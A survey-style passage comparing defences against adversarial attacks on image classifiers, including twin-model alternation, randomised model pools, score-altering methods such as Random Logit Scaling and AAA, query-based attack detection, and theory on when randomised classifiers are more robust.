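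The networks kept a clean accuracy of 93.5% to 94.1%, compared with 94.1% for ordinary training. Some of the accuracies on adversarial examples are higher, up to 98.6%, so they evidently exclude images that the networks misclassify even without an attack.

Abdelnabi and Fritz also tested three networks trained with the method of Pang and colleagues, which makes models differ in the probabilities they give to wrong classes. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that takes repeated steps along the gradient of a network whose weights are known. After 20 steps, accuracy on examples made against other members was 51% with Pang's method and 96% with the transfer penalty. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Pang's method, which was designed for networks that answer jointly. But DTF also works on outputs, and this result is further evidence that models can give different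 outputs and still share many weaknesses.

### Training on other models' adversarial examples

*MULDEF* (Srisakaokul, Yang and colleagues, 2018) is an older approach that needs no gradient penalties. It built a family of five networks one at a time, training each new network on the original pictures plus adversarial examples made for the earlier ones. Most adversarial examples fooled at most one of the five networks when training included examples made for all the earlier networks, but two or three when it included only those made for the latest one.

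At run time, MulDef picks one of its five networks at random for each input. The team tested it with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a network's weights to find the smallest change to an input that fools that network. On CIFAR-10, each network correctly labelled only 2% to 8% of the adversarial examples made to fool it, while the other four averaged about 75%, almost as good as their accuracy on clean pictures. MulDef picks the fooled network a fifth of the time, so overall accuracy should be about 61%, and the team measured 60.5%.

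The special training probably contributed little to that result. Networks built early in the sequence were not trained on the later networks' adversarial examples, yet they resisted them just as well as networks trained on such examples. The result is more likely due to the attack, because a change that only just fools one network will often fail on another, however they were trained. With the cruder fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel value by 0.05 in one large step, the other networks were right only 57% to 68% of the time. Here the training did seem to help, because networks trained on a given network's examples were 5 to 9 percentage points more accurate on them than networks that were not.

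An attacker who targets all five networks at once does much better. Running PGD on the sum of the five losses reduced MulDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 56% to 23%, not far above the 15% for one undefended network.

The team also tried an attacker who trains a substitute on the labels that MulDef returns. MulDef's accuracy on the resulting FGSM examples was 72.8%, against 70.3% for a single network, but on Carlini–Wagner examples it was lower, at 65.3% against 70.7%. In *Besting the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) later gave such an attacker the full training data and a choice of attack methods. They report that MulDef held up well against decision-based attacks but failed against this attacker. Even when the answers are random, an attacker can still learn a good imitation of the family as a whole.

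### Choosing the odds

MulDef gives every network the same chance of answering, which is a poor choice if some are much weaker than others. Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017), in *MTDeep*, instead treat the odds as the solution to a game. The operator commits to a probability for each network. The attacker learns these probabilities and picks the best attack from a fixed list. The operator therefore chooses the odds that maximise

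α × (accuracy under the attacker's best attack) + (1 − α) × (accuracy on clean pictures),

where α is the share of users who are attackers. If α is 0, the most accurate network answers everything. As α grows, the operator spreads the queries over more networks.

The team tried this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with three very different designs: a convolutional network, a simpler multilayer perceptron and a recurrent network. They made FGSM examples for each. The first three rows below give the share of pictures that each attack made each network mislabel. The last two rows are weighted averages of these, one using even odds and the other using the odds from the game when every user is an attacker (27.4%, 6.1% and 66.5%).

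| Network that answers | Attack on the convolutional network | Attack on the perceptron | Attack on the recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 88.4% | 52.5% | 25.4% |
| Perceptron | 63.6% | 98.0% | 61.9% |
| Recurrent | 64.3% | 75.9% | 90.4% |
| Random, even odds | 72.1% | 75.5% | 59.2% |
| Random, game odds | 70.8% | 70.8% | 70.8% |

If the defence picks each network with equal probability, the attacker's best choice is the attack on the perceptron, which succeeds 75.5% of the time. With the probabilities from the game, all three attacks succeed 70.8% of the time. Most of the benefit comes from choosing a network at random, since the best single network fails on 88.4% of pictures under its worst attack. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that a defence still failing on 71% of pictures is not much use by itself. The networks' weaknesses overlap too much, despite their different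 designs.

The odds mattered more on ImageNet, where the team used six well-known networks and universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on most of the pictures they are added to. Based on the team's figures, the best single network is 22% accurate under its worst pattern, and choosing among all six with even odds would raise this to 35%. The game odds achieve 42% and never use two of the networks.

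Choosing between two models with equal probability can also be worse than using one alone. In a test on MNIST networks already trained on adversarial examples, an even split between a convolutional network and a perceptron would let the best attack succeed on 23% of pictures, compared with 20% for the convolutional network alone. Using the convolutional network 60% of the time and the perceptron 40% would lower the success rate to 16%. The result is only suggestive, because the team ran the decisive attack on just 20 pictures.

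The attacker in this game prepares examples in advance and gains nothing from comparing answers, so the game leaves out the main way alternation defends against query attacks, which is by making some comparisons mix answers from two models. With three networks and even odds, two thirds of comparisons would be mixed, but the game odds on MNIST reduce this to 48%. An operator who moves p away from 1/2 to favour the more robust twin would face the same trade-off, because fewer comparisons would mix the twins.

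Adding models also increases the share of comparisons that mix two different models. With k equally likely models, that share is 1 − 1/k, which is 50% for twins and 80% for a family of five like MulDef. This may not slow an attack much, since an attacker can still focus on one model.

### Majority votes

*Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) considers a manufacturer that installs the same road-sign classifier in every car. An attacker who extracts the classifier from one car can design stickers that fool them all. In the paper's defence, fMTD, each car therefore makes its own set of models. To make each of its 20 models, the car adds random noise to the factory model's weights and retrains the result until it is accurate again. Making 20 road-sign models took about 45 minutes on a small computer of the kind used in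 vehicles.

All 20 models then classify each picture, and the majority decides the label. If too many disagree, the car treats the picture as a possible attack and can ask the driver. Going from 3 models to 20 raised the share of attacks that fMTD detected from about 50% to more than 90%. With enough noise in the weights, fMTD gave the correct label for 98% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10. However, it also raised false alarms, because the models disagreed about more than 20% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures. Accepting a label when 60% of the models agreed reduced this to 5–10%.

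These results come from Carlini–Wagner examples made for the factory model, and such examples barely transfer to other models anyway. Song and colleagues tried them on a single newly trained CIFAR-10 network, which mislabelled 17.3% of them. Networks of this design mislabel about 20% of clean pictures, so many of these errors may have been ordinary mistakes. The team did not test an attacker who queries the 20 models.

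On MNIST, models trained from scratch resisted nearly all of the attacks, while retrained copies of the factory model did noticeably worse. Copying cut training by up to three quarters, but the copies kept more of the original's weaknesses. This comparison bears directly on DTF, whose twin is also a retrained copy.

All 20 models vote, so a query attacker would get the same label for the same picture until the car retrains its set. A faster version of fMTD starts with three randomly chosen models and adds others only until enough of them agree, which takes between 3 and 8 models on average. Repeated queries could then return different labels for a picture on which the 20 models disagree.

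### Pools that expire

Morphence-2.0 (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) also starts by adding noise to a base model's weights. It makes a pool of ten models and retrains each on differently shifted or rotated pictures. It then trains most of them on adversarial examples with the correct labels. This adversarial training makes a network more robust but usually less accurate on clean pictures.

A detector sends pictures that look unlike the training data to the adversarially trained models and all other pictures to the remaining models. The most confident model in the chosen group answers. After 1,000 queries, a new pool of models replaces the whole pool.

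The team tested this with SPSA, a score-based attack that estimates gradients from random probes, much as NES does. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Under SPSA | Clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 83.6% |
| One adversarially trained model | 59.1% | 75.4% |
| Expiring pools, no detector | 62.8% | 82.7% |
| Expiring pools, lenient detector | 70.1% | 83.3% |
| Expiring pools, strict detector | 75.1% | 79.4% |

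Adversarial training accounts for 20 points of the improvement under attack, and the strict detector for another 12. Replacing one model with a changing pool adds less than 4 points, though it also recovers most of the lost clean accuracy. The changing pool hinders a query attack much less than DTF's alternation hindered NES.

The serving rule probably explains part of the difference. As long as the pool stays the same, a given picture always goes to the same model, so an attacker who repeats a query gets the same answer. Most comparisons between similar pictures also involve only one model. When an altered picture goes to a different model, the scores may jump, but the jump always comes at the same place.

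On CIFAR-10, expiry does not invalidate much of the attacker's work either. When Amich and colleagues tried SPSA examples that had fooled one pool on later pools, about 79% still worked, compared with only 13% on MNIST. All the pools came from the same base model and were trained on the same kinds of data, which was evidently enough to preserve most of the base model's weaknesses on CIFAR-10.

A quota of 1,000 queries per pool would also be hard to maintain in a busy service, because the operator has to train new pools as fast as customers use them up. If training a pool takes an hour and customers send 100 queries a second, each pool has to serve 360,000 queries. The attacker then has an hour to attack each pool, which is plenty of time for a score-based attack.

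### One model for each customer

Abdelnabi and Fritz instead give each customer one of their disjoint models to keep. The model answers without randomness, so an attacker who queries their own copy sees consistent scores and can break it as easily as any ordinary network. The defence protects the other customers, most of whom have a different model.

With n models, the attacker's copy matches a given victim's with probability 1/n, and when it does, the attack nearly always works. With three models, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 95.8% on the non-matching copies, so average accuracy over all customers was two thirds of that, or 63.9%. With eight models, accuracy on the non-matching copies fell to 89.9%, because it is harder to keep eight networks different from one another, but average accuracy rose to 78.7% because a match was less likely.

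An attacker can improve the odds by buying more copies. If the seller assigns eight models at random, collecting all of them takes about 22 purchases on average; with four models, it takes about 8. To test what an attacker could do with several models, Abdelnabi and Fritz ran PGD on their averaged logits. When the attack used three of the four models in a set, accuracy on those three fell to 0.1% or less. In the combination that left out the fourth model, that model still got at least 96.9% right. When the attack used all four, no model got more than 0.1% right.

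The four models had been trained specifically to resist one another's adversarial examples, yet almost every picture could still be changed, within the same small bound, to fool all of them. Low transfer between models means only that an attacker who sees just one of them is unlikely to find any weaknesses they share. An attacker who queries a DTF system, however, reaches both twins from the start. Such an attacker doesn't have the gradients that this attack used, but the average of the attacker's estimates points towards those gradients.

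### Refusing to answer

The schemes so far label every picture, except when fMTD calls on the driver. The barrier zone defence by Mahmood and colleagues can refuse to give a label. It uses several networks, each with its own secret transformation of the picture, which multiplies the list of pixel values by a fixed matrix, adds a fixed vector and resizes the result. The system returns a label only if every network agrees on it. An attacker therefore has to find one change to the picture that leads every network to the same wrong label despite their different transformations. The networks tend to disagree on pictures near the border between two classes, which creates a zone of refusals that the attacker has to cross.

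The team used secret transformations because they found that simply combining different networks gave little security. They tested MulDef, the ensemble method of Pang and colleagues, and a pair made up of a VGG-16 and a ResNet-56, and judged none of them secure.

They report that barrier zones kept attack success below 15% on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, across 14 attacks. These included decision-based attacks and attacks through substitute models. They left out score-based attacks, arguing that a defence can block them by hiding useful gradients without offering real security. This is a valid concern about DTF, which Farshadfar and colleagues tested only with score-based attacks. The two defences therefore have no test in common.

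A refusal counts as a success for the defence in these figures, so a system that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero. Mahmood and colleagues therefore also report the difference between the undefended network's accuracy on clean pictures and the defended system's accuracy under attack. For example, if the undefended network is right on 94% of clean pictures, the defended one is right on 85%, and attacks succeed on 10% of those, the defended system still labels 76.5% correctly, a drop of 17.5 points. A system that refused everything would have a drop of 94 points. They accept that their defence may lose a good deal of clean accuracy, and adding networks increases both the security and the loss.

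The same rule would be easy to apply to DTF's twins. The operator would run both on every picture and refuse to answer whenever their labels differed. The twins make 564 and 613 mistakes on the 10,000 clean pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set, so they disagree on between 49 and 1,177 pictures, depending on how far their mistakes overlap. An attacker would have to fool both twins in the same way. But each query would take twice the computing, and the answers would become consistent again. If the system also returned scores, such as the twins' average, a score-based attacker would have a fixed function to follow.

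### What extra models reveal

Anyone who develops a classifier ends up with many versions that are about equally good. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the Rashomon set, which contains all models of a given kind that come within a small tolerance of the best one, typically a loss of 1% to 3% in accuracy. The name comes from the film in which several witnesses describe the same event differently. The accuracy of DTF's preferred twin is within half a point of f's, so both would usually belong to such a set.

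In this proposal, one model answers every query until the operator notices an attack. The operator then switches, without retraining, to another model in the set that the attack doesn't fool. Until the switch, an attacker querying the system sees consistent answers, so the defence does not slow the search for an adversarial example. It limits how long an example stays useful, but only if the operator notices the attack.

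The drawback is a loss of privacy, because a trained model contains some information about its training data and each further model an attacker sees adds more. Hsu and colleagues prove a limit on this for decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no questions. The information that one tree reveals about its training data grows at most in proportion to the number of its leaves (end points) times the logarithm of the number of features, so a small tree reveals little. By the same argument, the limit for ten such trees is ten times as high.

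They illustrate the trade-off on COMPAS, a dataset about whether criminal defendants reoffend, by choosing sets of decision trees with varying diversity. The more diverse sets kept higher accuracy under attack, but they also allowed a more accurate reconstruction of the training data. Most of this work concerns decision trees and linear models. They report similar trends for small neural networks, but it remains unclear how much a second ResNet would reveal about its training data.

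Twins probably expose only a little more about the training data, since an attacker sees the scores of just two models and not their weights. The exposure could matter more for pools that expire, because a patient attacker can eventually query dozens of models trained on the same data. Giving each customer one model limits what any single customer can learn, unless several customers share their results. An operator who trains on medical scans has more reason to worry about this than one who trains on photographs of ships and animals.

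The table below sets out each scheme's answers to the two design questions, and what they mean for someone who attacks by sending queries.

| Scheme | How the models come to differ | Who answers | Does one attacker see inconsistent answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTF | Penalty on similar outputs | One of two, at random | Yes |
| Orthogonal models | Penalty on similar gradients | The new network only | No |
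| Disjoint models | Penalties on transfer and, early on, similar gradients | One fixed model per customer | No, unless they obtain several copies |
| MulDef | Training on earlier models' adversarial examples | One of five, at random with even odds | Yes |
| MTDeep | Different network designs | One of several, at random with odds from a game | Yes, but less often than with even odds |
| fMTD | Noise in the weights, then retraining | Majority vote of 20 | No, except in the faster version |
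| Morphence-2.0 | Noise in the weights, altered training pictures, adversarial training of most members | The most confident model in the group that a detector selects | Only when the pool expires |
| Barrier zones | A secret transformation for each network | All must agree, or the system refuses | No |
| Rashomon set | Choice among near-equally accurate models | One model until the operator detects an attack | Only when the operator switches |

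## Defences that change one model's answers

Alternating between twin models protects a classifier because the attacker can no longer trust the difference between two answers. An operator can get much the same effect from a single network by altering the input image, the network's internal calculations or the output scores. Most of these methods need no extra training and only one set of weights, so they are the natural baseline for judging what a second model adds.

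### Random noise at three points

RND adds noise to the picture itself, which lowers accuracy somewhat. Qin and colleagues tested it on a larger CIFAR-10 network than the one used for DTF and found that noise of size 0.02 lowered accuracy from 96.6% to 93.6%. After they fine-tuned the network on noisy pictures for 50 epochs, its accuracy was 92.4% with noise of size 0.05.

The randomised feature defence adds noise to the output of a hidden layer, usually the last one before the logits, while boundary defence adds it to the logits themselves. Suppose a picture has logits of 2 for cat and 1 for dog, and the operator adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each. The gap between the two logits then averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1.41, so dog scores higher than cat on about 24% of queries. The same noise would almost never change the label of a picture with a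 gap of 10.

Dashtbani and colleagues compared these methods with their own Random Logit Scaling on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 and 10,000 queries per picture:

| Defence | Accuracy lost (points) | NES success | Square Attack success | SignHunter success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND, noise 0.01 | 0.78 | 96.3% | 89.8% | 73.7% |
| Randomised feature defence | 0.64 | 84.9% | 70.9% | 45.1% |
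| Boundary defence | 0.44 | 87.4% | 66.2% | 43.1% |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 79.4% | 59.9% | 18.8% |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 73.0% | 43.1% | 17.9% |

Noise added near the output seems to protect better and do less harm than noise added to the image, but not for every network. On VGG-16, Square Attack succeeded 95.5% of the time against boundary defence and 69.4% against RND. One possible reason is that a fixed amount of noise has less effect on a network with large logits. The randomised feature defence has a similar problem, and its noise had to be tuned separately for each network, with final sizes from 0.35 to 3.

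### Multiplying the logits

Random Logit Scaling avoids the problem of scale by multiplying all the logits by a random number m, drawn anew for each query. This raises the ratio of any two class probabilities to the power m. Since m is positive, the classes stay in the same order and the label never changes.

With the logits above, the true margin is 0.46, but the attacker sees 0.23 if m is 0.5 and 0.99 if m is 5. These swings are too large for the attacker to notice a change to the picture that lowers the true margin by 0.01.

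With the wider range, the defence gives customers little more than the label. If m is drawn evenly between 0.5 and 1,000, it exceeds 5 on more than 99% of queries, and even this rather uncertain prediction of cat then gets a score of almost 1. Dashtbani and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.0448, which also suggests that nearly all top scores are close to 1. The network is 95.53% accurate, so its calibration error would be 0.0447 if its top score were 1 for every picture.

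The narrower range, 0.5 to 10, preserves more information, including information an attacker can use. Its calibration error is 0.040, compared with 0.027 for the undefended network. The team assumes the attacker receives the scaled logits, in which case the attacker can cancel m exactly by dividing one logit by another.

### Making progress look like failure

Some defences mislead the attacker without any randomness. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposes one called AAA. It divides the possible margins between the two highest logits into intervals, by default 6 wide. Within each interval it reverses the trend, so a true margin of 5 appears as 1 and a true margin of 4 appears as 2. An attacker whose change lowers the true margin within an interval therefore sees a higher margin and discards the change.

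The attacker does see a large drop when the true margin crosses from one interval to the next. A true margin of 6.1 appears as 11.9, and one of 5.9 appears as 0.1. But an attacker who accepts that step is stuck, because any change that lowers the true margin further but leaves it above zero looks worse. They need a single change that takes the true margin from 5.9 to below zero.

The operator produces the false margin by adjusting the logits in up to 100 small steps. The same steps move the network's confidence towards a calibrated value, which the operator works out beforehand from labelled images. On a CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28, this adjustment lowered the calibration error from 3.5% to 2.5% and left accuracy unchanged.

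Chen and colleagues attacked that network with Square Attack, using 2,500 queries and an ℓ∞ bound of 0.031. Robust accuracy was 0.1% without a defence, 49% with RND and 81% with AAA. An ensemble of three networks, trained so that adversarial examples would not transfer easily between them, reached only 24%. The ensemble used smaller networks, so the comparison is not exact. But its members answered together, which gave the attacker a fixed function to query, and the differences between the networks did not compensate for that.

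AAA did less well against QueryNet, an attack that trains substitute models on the answers it receives. AAA's robust accuracy fell to 50%, which was still far higher than the ensemble's 8%.

The simple form of AAA is easy to beat once the attacker knows that the trend is reversed. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed a second form, in which the false margin follows a sine wave around the true one. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, argue that any smooth curve has stretches where the attacker can work out which way to go. Their defence breaks the curve into many short pieces, which alternate between a high branch, where progress looks like progress, and a low branch, where it looks like failure. With their default settings, the first form of AAA and Dashed Line Defence would show an attacker these margins:

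| True margin | Margin shown by AAA | Margin shown by Dashed Line Defence |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| 3.9 | 2.1 | 4.53 |
| 3.8 | 2.2 | 0.66 |
| 3.7 | 2.3 | 4.39 |

An attacker at a margin of 3.9 who finds a picture with a true margin of 3.8 sees a large improvement and accepts it. They are now on a low branch, where every further drop in the true margin within the same interval looks worse.

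Fu and colleagues prove a bound on attack success for a randomised version of the defence, in which each answer comes from the high branch with probability p. Suppose no single step can change the true margin by more than ε, and the picture starts with a margin of at least τ, the width of an interval. Then an ordinary attack succeeds with probability at most p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋, however many queries it makes. If p is 1/2, τ is 6 and ε is 0.5, the bound is 1 in 2,048.

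Real attacks do far better than this. On an ImageNet WideResNet-50, Square Attack still fooled the defended network on 28% of pictures within 2,500 queries, compared with 98% for the undefended network. Many pictures probably start with a margin below 6, and the attack's first squares are large enough to change the margin by much more than 0.5. The first form of AAA did about equally well, at 27%, so the reason to prefer the broken line is how it handles attackers who know about the defence.

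### A second function without a second network

The Gradient Confusion Defence, by Javeri and colleagues, is the closest of these methods to a twin. The operator calculates altered scores for each picture, chosen so that the slope an attacker measures points away from the true one. Write f for the margin from the network's true scores y, and f̃ for the margin from the altered scores ỹ. The operator looks for the ỹ that gives the lowest value of

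∇f(x) · ∇f̃(x), subject to |y₁ − ỹ₁| + … + |y_K − ỹ_K| ≤ ξ,

where K is the number of classes. The top class must also stay the same. The limit ξ, which the team set to 0.5, controls how far the scores may move. At that limit, the operator can shift a quarter of the total probability from some classes to others.

The problem is circular, since the slope of the altered margin depends on the altered scores, which the operator hasn't chosen yet. The team avoids this by assuming that the altered logits respond to changes in the picture as the true ones do. The operator calculates how strongly each logit responds to each pixel value and derives the direction in which the altered margin should change. A numerical optimiser then finds scores that bring the change as close to this direction as the limit allows. Finally, the operator rescales the scores to add up to 1 and, if the wrong class has the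 highest score, swaps that score with the correct class's. For ImageNet, the optimiser adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 scores to save time.

The altered margin f̃ has the same role as the twin's margin, but the operator computes it from f instead of training a network to produce it. Every answer comes from f̃, so the attacker gets consistent answers that lead the attack in a poor direction.

On ten CIFAR-10 pictures, the average angle between the true and exposed gradients was 25° to 28° during a run of Square Attack, compared with 8° to 10° for AAA. On ImageNet pictures, many of the angles were near 50°, still well short of the 180° that would reverse the direction. A small step along a direction that is 27° off makes 89% as much progress as a perfect step, and at that angle a random step would give a misleading answer only about 15% of the time.

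The angle alone is therefore unlikely to explain how well the defence works. Javeri and colleagues argue that the errors compound because they persist from one query to the next, but accept that their measurements don't prove this. Another likely reason the defence works is that the optimiser's answer changes from one picture to the next. The team's approximation ignores those changes, but they affect an attacker who compares two answers.

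### The comparison on CIFAR-10

Javeri and colleagues tested five of these defences on a ResNet-18, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a budget of 1,000 queries. The table gives attack success rates. The first three attacks had an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05, while BruSLeAttack changes only a few pixels.

| Defence | Square Attack | SignHunter | Bandits | BruSLeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 79.8% |
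| RND, noise 0.01 | 80.5% | 66.5% | 41.5% | 82.9% |
| Boundary defence | 64.1% | 38.8% | 47.7% | 68.6% |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 47.3% | 21.1% | 25.1% | 51.8% |
| AAA, sine form | 43.4% | 32.1% | 38.1% | 66.8% |
| Gradient Confusion Defence | 30.7% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 38.6% |

Gradient Confusion does best against every attack except Bandits, against which Random Logit Scaling does slightly better. The team used the narrower range for Random Logit Scaling. In the earlier tests by Dashtbani and colleagues, the wider range cut Bandits' success from 26% to 2% but made the scores nearly useless. The ranking also depends on the network. On ViT-B/16, a different type of ImageNet classifier called a vision transformer, Square Attack succeeded on 34% of pictures against Gradient Confusion but only 27% against AAA.

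Most of the remaining successes are quick. Against Gradient Confusion, Square Attack's successes took 11 queries on average, so at least half of them took no more than 22. Many probably came from the opening stripes or the first few squares, before the attacker had learned much from the scores. A defence that never changes the label can't prevent these successes, because the network misclassifies the altered picture. Twins can prevent them only if the picture happens to go to a model that it doesn't fool.

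The comparison did not include DTF, so it does not show how twins rank against these methods. In separate tests with the same budget, DTF held Bandits to 35%. That would fall in the middle of the table, but Bandits was also weaker in those tests, even against the undefended network.

### What each defence costs

| Defence | Extra training | Extra running cost | Accuracy | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
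| DTF | 20 epochs, or 30 to 40 minutes | Memory for a second network | Falls from 94.4% to 94.1% | Vary with the model that answers |
| RND | None, or optional fine-tuning | Negligible | Falls by 0.8 points | Vary at random |
| Randomised feature defence | None, but the noise needs tuning | Negligible | Falls by 0.6 points | Vary at random |
| Boundary defence | None | Negligible | Falls by 0.4 points | Vary at random |
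| Random Logit Scaling | None | Negligible | Unchanged | Confidence usually too high |
| AAA | None, but calibration needs labelled pictures | About 14% more time | Almost unchanged | Altered, but better calibrated |
| Gradient Confusion Defence | None | About 15% more time | Unchanged | Largest average change |
| Dashed Line Defence | None | Negligible | Unchanged | Logit margin moves by up to 6 |

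A second set of weights takes up little memory for a network as small as ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights occupying roughly 45 megabytes. Dashtbani and colleagues object that an ensemble needs more resources as the number of models grows, but DTF avoids part of this increase because only one twin processes each query. The extra memory and the second training run matter more for large networks.

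AAA adds about 0.15 milliseconds per picture on the graphics card that Chen and colleagues used. This time doesn't depend on the size of the network, so the percentage increase would be smaller for a slower network. The 15% for Gradient Confusion is surprisingly low, because the method has to calculate gradients for every query, and even one gradient usually takes at least as long as classifying the picture.

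It is harder to judge how much the distortion of the scores matters. Javeri and colleagues added up the absolute changes to the class probabilities for each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The average total was 0.11 for RND, 0.26 for boundary defence, 0.28 for AAA, 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling and 0.58 for Gradient Confusion. Gradient Confusion exceeds its limit of 0.5, presumably because the rescaling and any swap come after the optimiser has finished.

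Dashed Line Defence can also considerably change the confidence a customer sees for an image. If only two classes are plausible, a logit margin of 4 means 98% confidence, but the defence can report that margin as 0.6, which means 65%. For DTF, Farshadfar and colleagues plotted cosine similarities, which can't be converted into changes in probability, so it is unclear whether twin models distort the scores more or less than these methods do.

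The methods also need different kinds of access. An operator who buys a classifier without access to its internals can still add RND before it, or Random Logit Scaling, AAA or Dashed Line Defence after it. Gradient Confusion and the randomised feature defence need access to the network's internals. DTF needs the network's weights and suitable training data as well.

### Attackers who ignore the scores

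Random Logit Scaling, AAA, Gradient Confusion and Dashed Line Defence all preserve the label, which protects accuracy but does not stop decision-based attacks. An attacker who finds the scores misleading can ignore them and use only the labels. These defences therefore cannot force an attacker to make more queries than the best decision-based attack needs, and an operator could get at least as much protection by returning only labels.

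Chen and colleagues consider decision-based attacks too slow to be a serious threat. In their tests, one such attack, RamBo, hardly affected an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 2,500 queries and an ℓ2 bound of 1.5, leaving its accuracy at 94.1%. But with a bound of 2.5, accuracy fell to 10.4%. A change of that size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each colour value by about 0.045, which is within the usual ℓ∞ bound of 0.05.

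AAA would not have helped against RamBo, which uses only the labels, because AAA leaves those unchanged. A network protected by AAA kept 63% accuracy under Square Attack with the same bound and number of queries. An attacker would do much better against AAA with RamBo than with Square Attack, so the 63% overstates the protection.

The clearest advantage a second model could have over methods that only alter scores is that twins can also disagree about the label, especially near the border between two classes. Many decision-based attacks rely on this border staying in one place, so twins might resist them better. However, the three noise defences also change labels near the border, without a second network, and the tests of DTF included no decision-based attacks.

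### Recognising an attack from its queries

An operator can also leave the answers unchanged and look for attacks among the incoming pictures. An attack sends many near-copies of one picture, which ordinary customers rarely do. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) detects attacks by looking for these near-copies. For each query, the system rounds the pixel values coarsely and puts them in one list. It then turns every run of 20 neighbouring values into a hash, a scrambled number that reveals nothing about the original values. A CIFAR-10 picture gives 3,053 hashes, of which the system stores the 50 largest as a fingerprint. Changing one pixel value affects at most 20 of these hashes, so a near-copy has almost the same fingerprint. If a new fingerprint shares more than a set number of hashes with a stored one, the system rejects the query.

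Li and colleagues tested this system on five attacks, including score-based and decision-based versions of NES. It usually detected an attack within two to six queries, but took up to 40 for Boundary Attack, which starts from a different picture. It flagged more than 90% of the queries in each of the other attacks. Rejecting the flagged queries reduced the success rate to zero, even for attackers who continued after being detected.

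This approach combines well with twins, because it doesn't depend on how the classifier answers. Fu and colleagues point out that detection forces attackers to use fewer queries, while alternation makes them need more. Submitting the same picture repeatedly to average out the alternation also produces identical fingerprints, which are the easiest to catch. Instead of rejecting flagged queries, the operator could alternate between f and h for those and answer the rest with f alone. Most customers would then get consistent scores and f's full accuracy. Near-identical frames from a fixed camera, for example, could easily set off a false alarm, but this would do the customer very little harm.

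Detection can't stop an attack that succeeds on its first query, as Square Attack sometimes does with its opening stripes. The operator also has to store the fingerprints, and Li and colleagues suggest clearing them every day or two to save space. An attacker could evade detection by spreading queries over many of these periods, though an attack that needs thousands of queries would then take a long time.

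## How much robustness two models can add

A limit on queries protects a classifier only if the attacker needs queries. An attacker who has the weights of both f and h can search for adversarial examples on their own computer. The only thing they don't know is which model will answer when they submit an example.

For each picture, this attacker picks the allowed change most likely to cause a wrong answer. Adversarial risk is the classifier's average probability of a wrong answer over all pictures attacked this way. It includes ordinary mistakes, because the attacker may also leave a picture unchanged. A single model gets each attacked picture either right or wrong, but a random choice between two models can also get it wrong half of the time. The benefit of a second model depends on how many attacked pictures have this intermediate result.

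### The case for randomness

*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) treats the problem as a game with two classes of input. The defender picks a classifier, and the attacker chooses whether and how to change each input, with a penalty λ, between 0 and 1, for each one altered. The best attack moves only the inputs that can cross the boundary between the classes. The strips on either side of the boundary then contain no inputs of their own class, so the defender would do better to swap the labels there. But that makes a different attack work better. Pinot and colleagues prove that the game has no pure Nash equilibrium, meaning that no fixed classifier and fixed attack are the best replies to each other.

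They use a drawing to illustrate the value of mixing. In it, an attacker can fool a simple classifier on eight points. Moving the boundary blocks five of these attacks but makes four new ones possible, leaving seven. Choosing randomly between the original classifier and one with swapped labels near the boundary leaves two attacks that always work and nine that work half of the time, six old and three new. The expected number of successes is then 2 + 9/2 = 6.5.

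Their theorem generalises this to any classifier. Adding a second classifier that is the best reply to the optimal attack on the first gives a mixture with a lower penalised risk than the first alone, if the mixture uses the first with a probability greater than both λ and 1 − λ.

This result requires the penalty. The second classifier is used with a probability below λ, so an attacker would gain less than the penalty from a change that fools only that classifier. This low probability also limits the benefit of mixing. An attacker can always reuse the best attack on the first classifier, which stops working only when the second is used, so mixing lowers the penalised risk by less than λ. With a penalty of 0.05, the guaranteed improvement is less than five percentage points, and without a penalty there is no guarantee. Pinot and colleagues also trained a pair of networks along these lines,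 but Dbouk and Shanbhag later showed that the pair was less robust than one adversarially trained network.

Without the penalty, the conclusion for two classes reverses. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every randomised two-class classifier, some deterministic one does at least as well. Suppose a mail system picks one of two spam filters at random, with equal odds. It could instead run both and block a message if either filter flags it, or only if both do. The risk of the random system is exactly the average of the risks of these two rules, so the better rule is at least as good as choosing at random. However, the fixed rule must run both filters on every message, and it gives a query attacker consistent answers.

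Image classifiers usually have more than two classes, and in that setting a random classifier can be more robust than any deterministic one. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut et al., 2025) gives an example with five equally likely inputs in a ring, each of a different class. An attacker can move any two neighbours to the same point. A deterministic classifier has to give that point one label, so it can protect at most one of each pair of neighbours. It can therefore protect at most two of the five inputs, which makes its risk at least 3/5. A random classifier can give each of the two labels half the time wherever neighbours overlap, which lowers the risk to 1/2. The paper also constructs distributions for which the gap in risk between the best deterministic and the best random classifier approaches 1/2.

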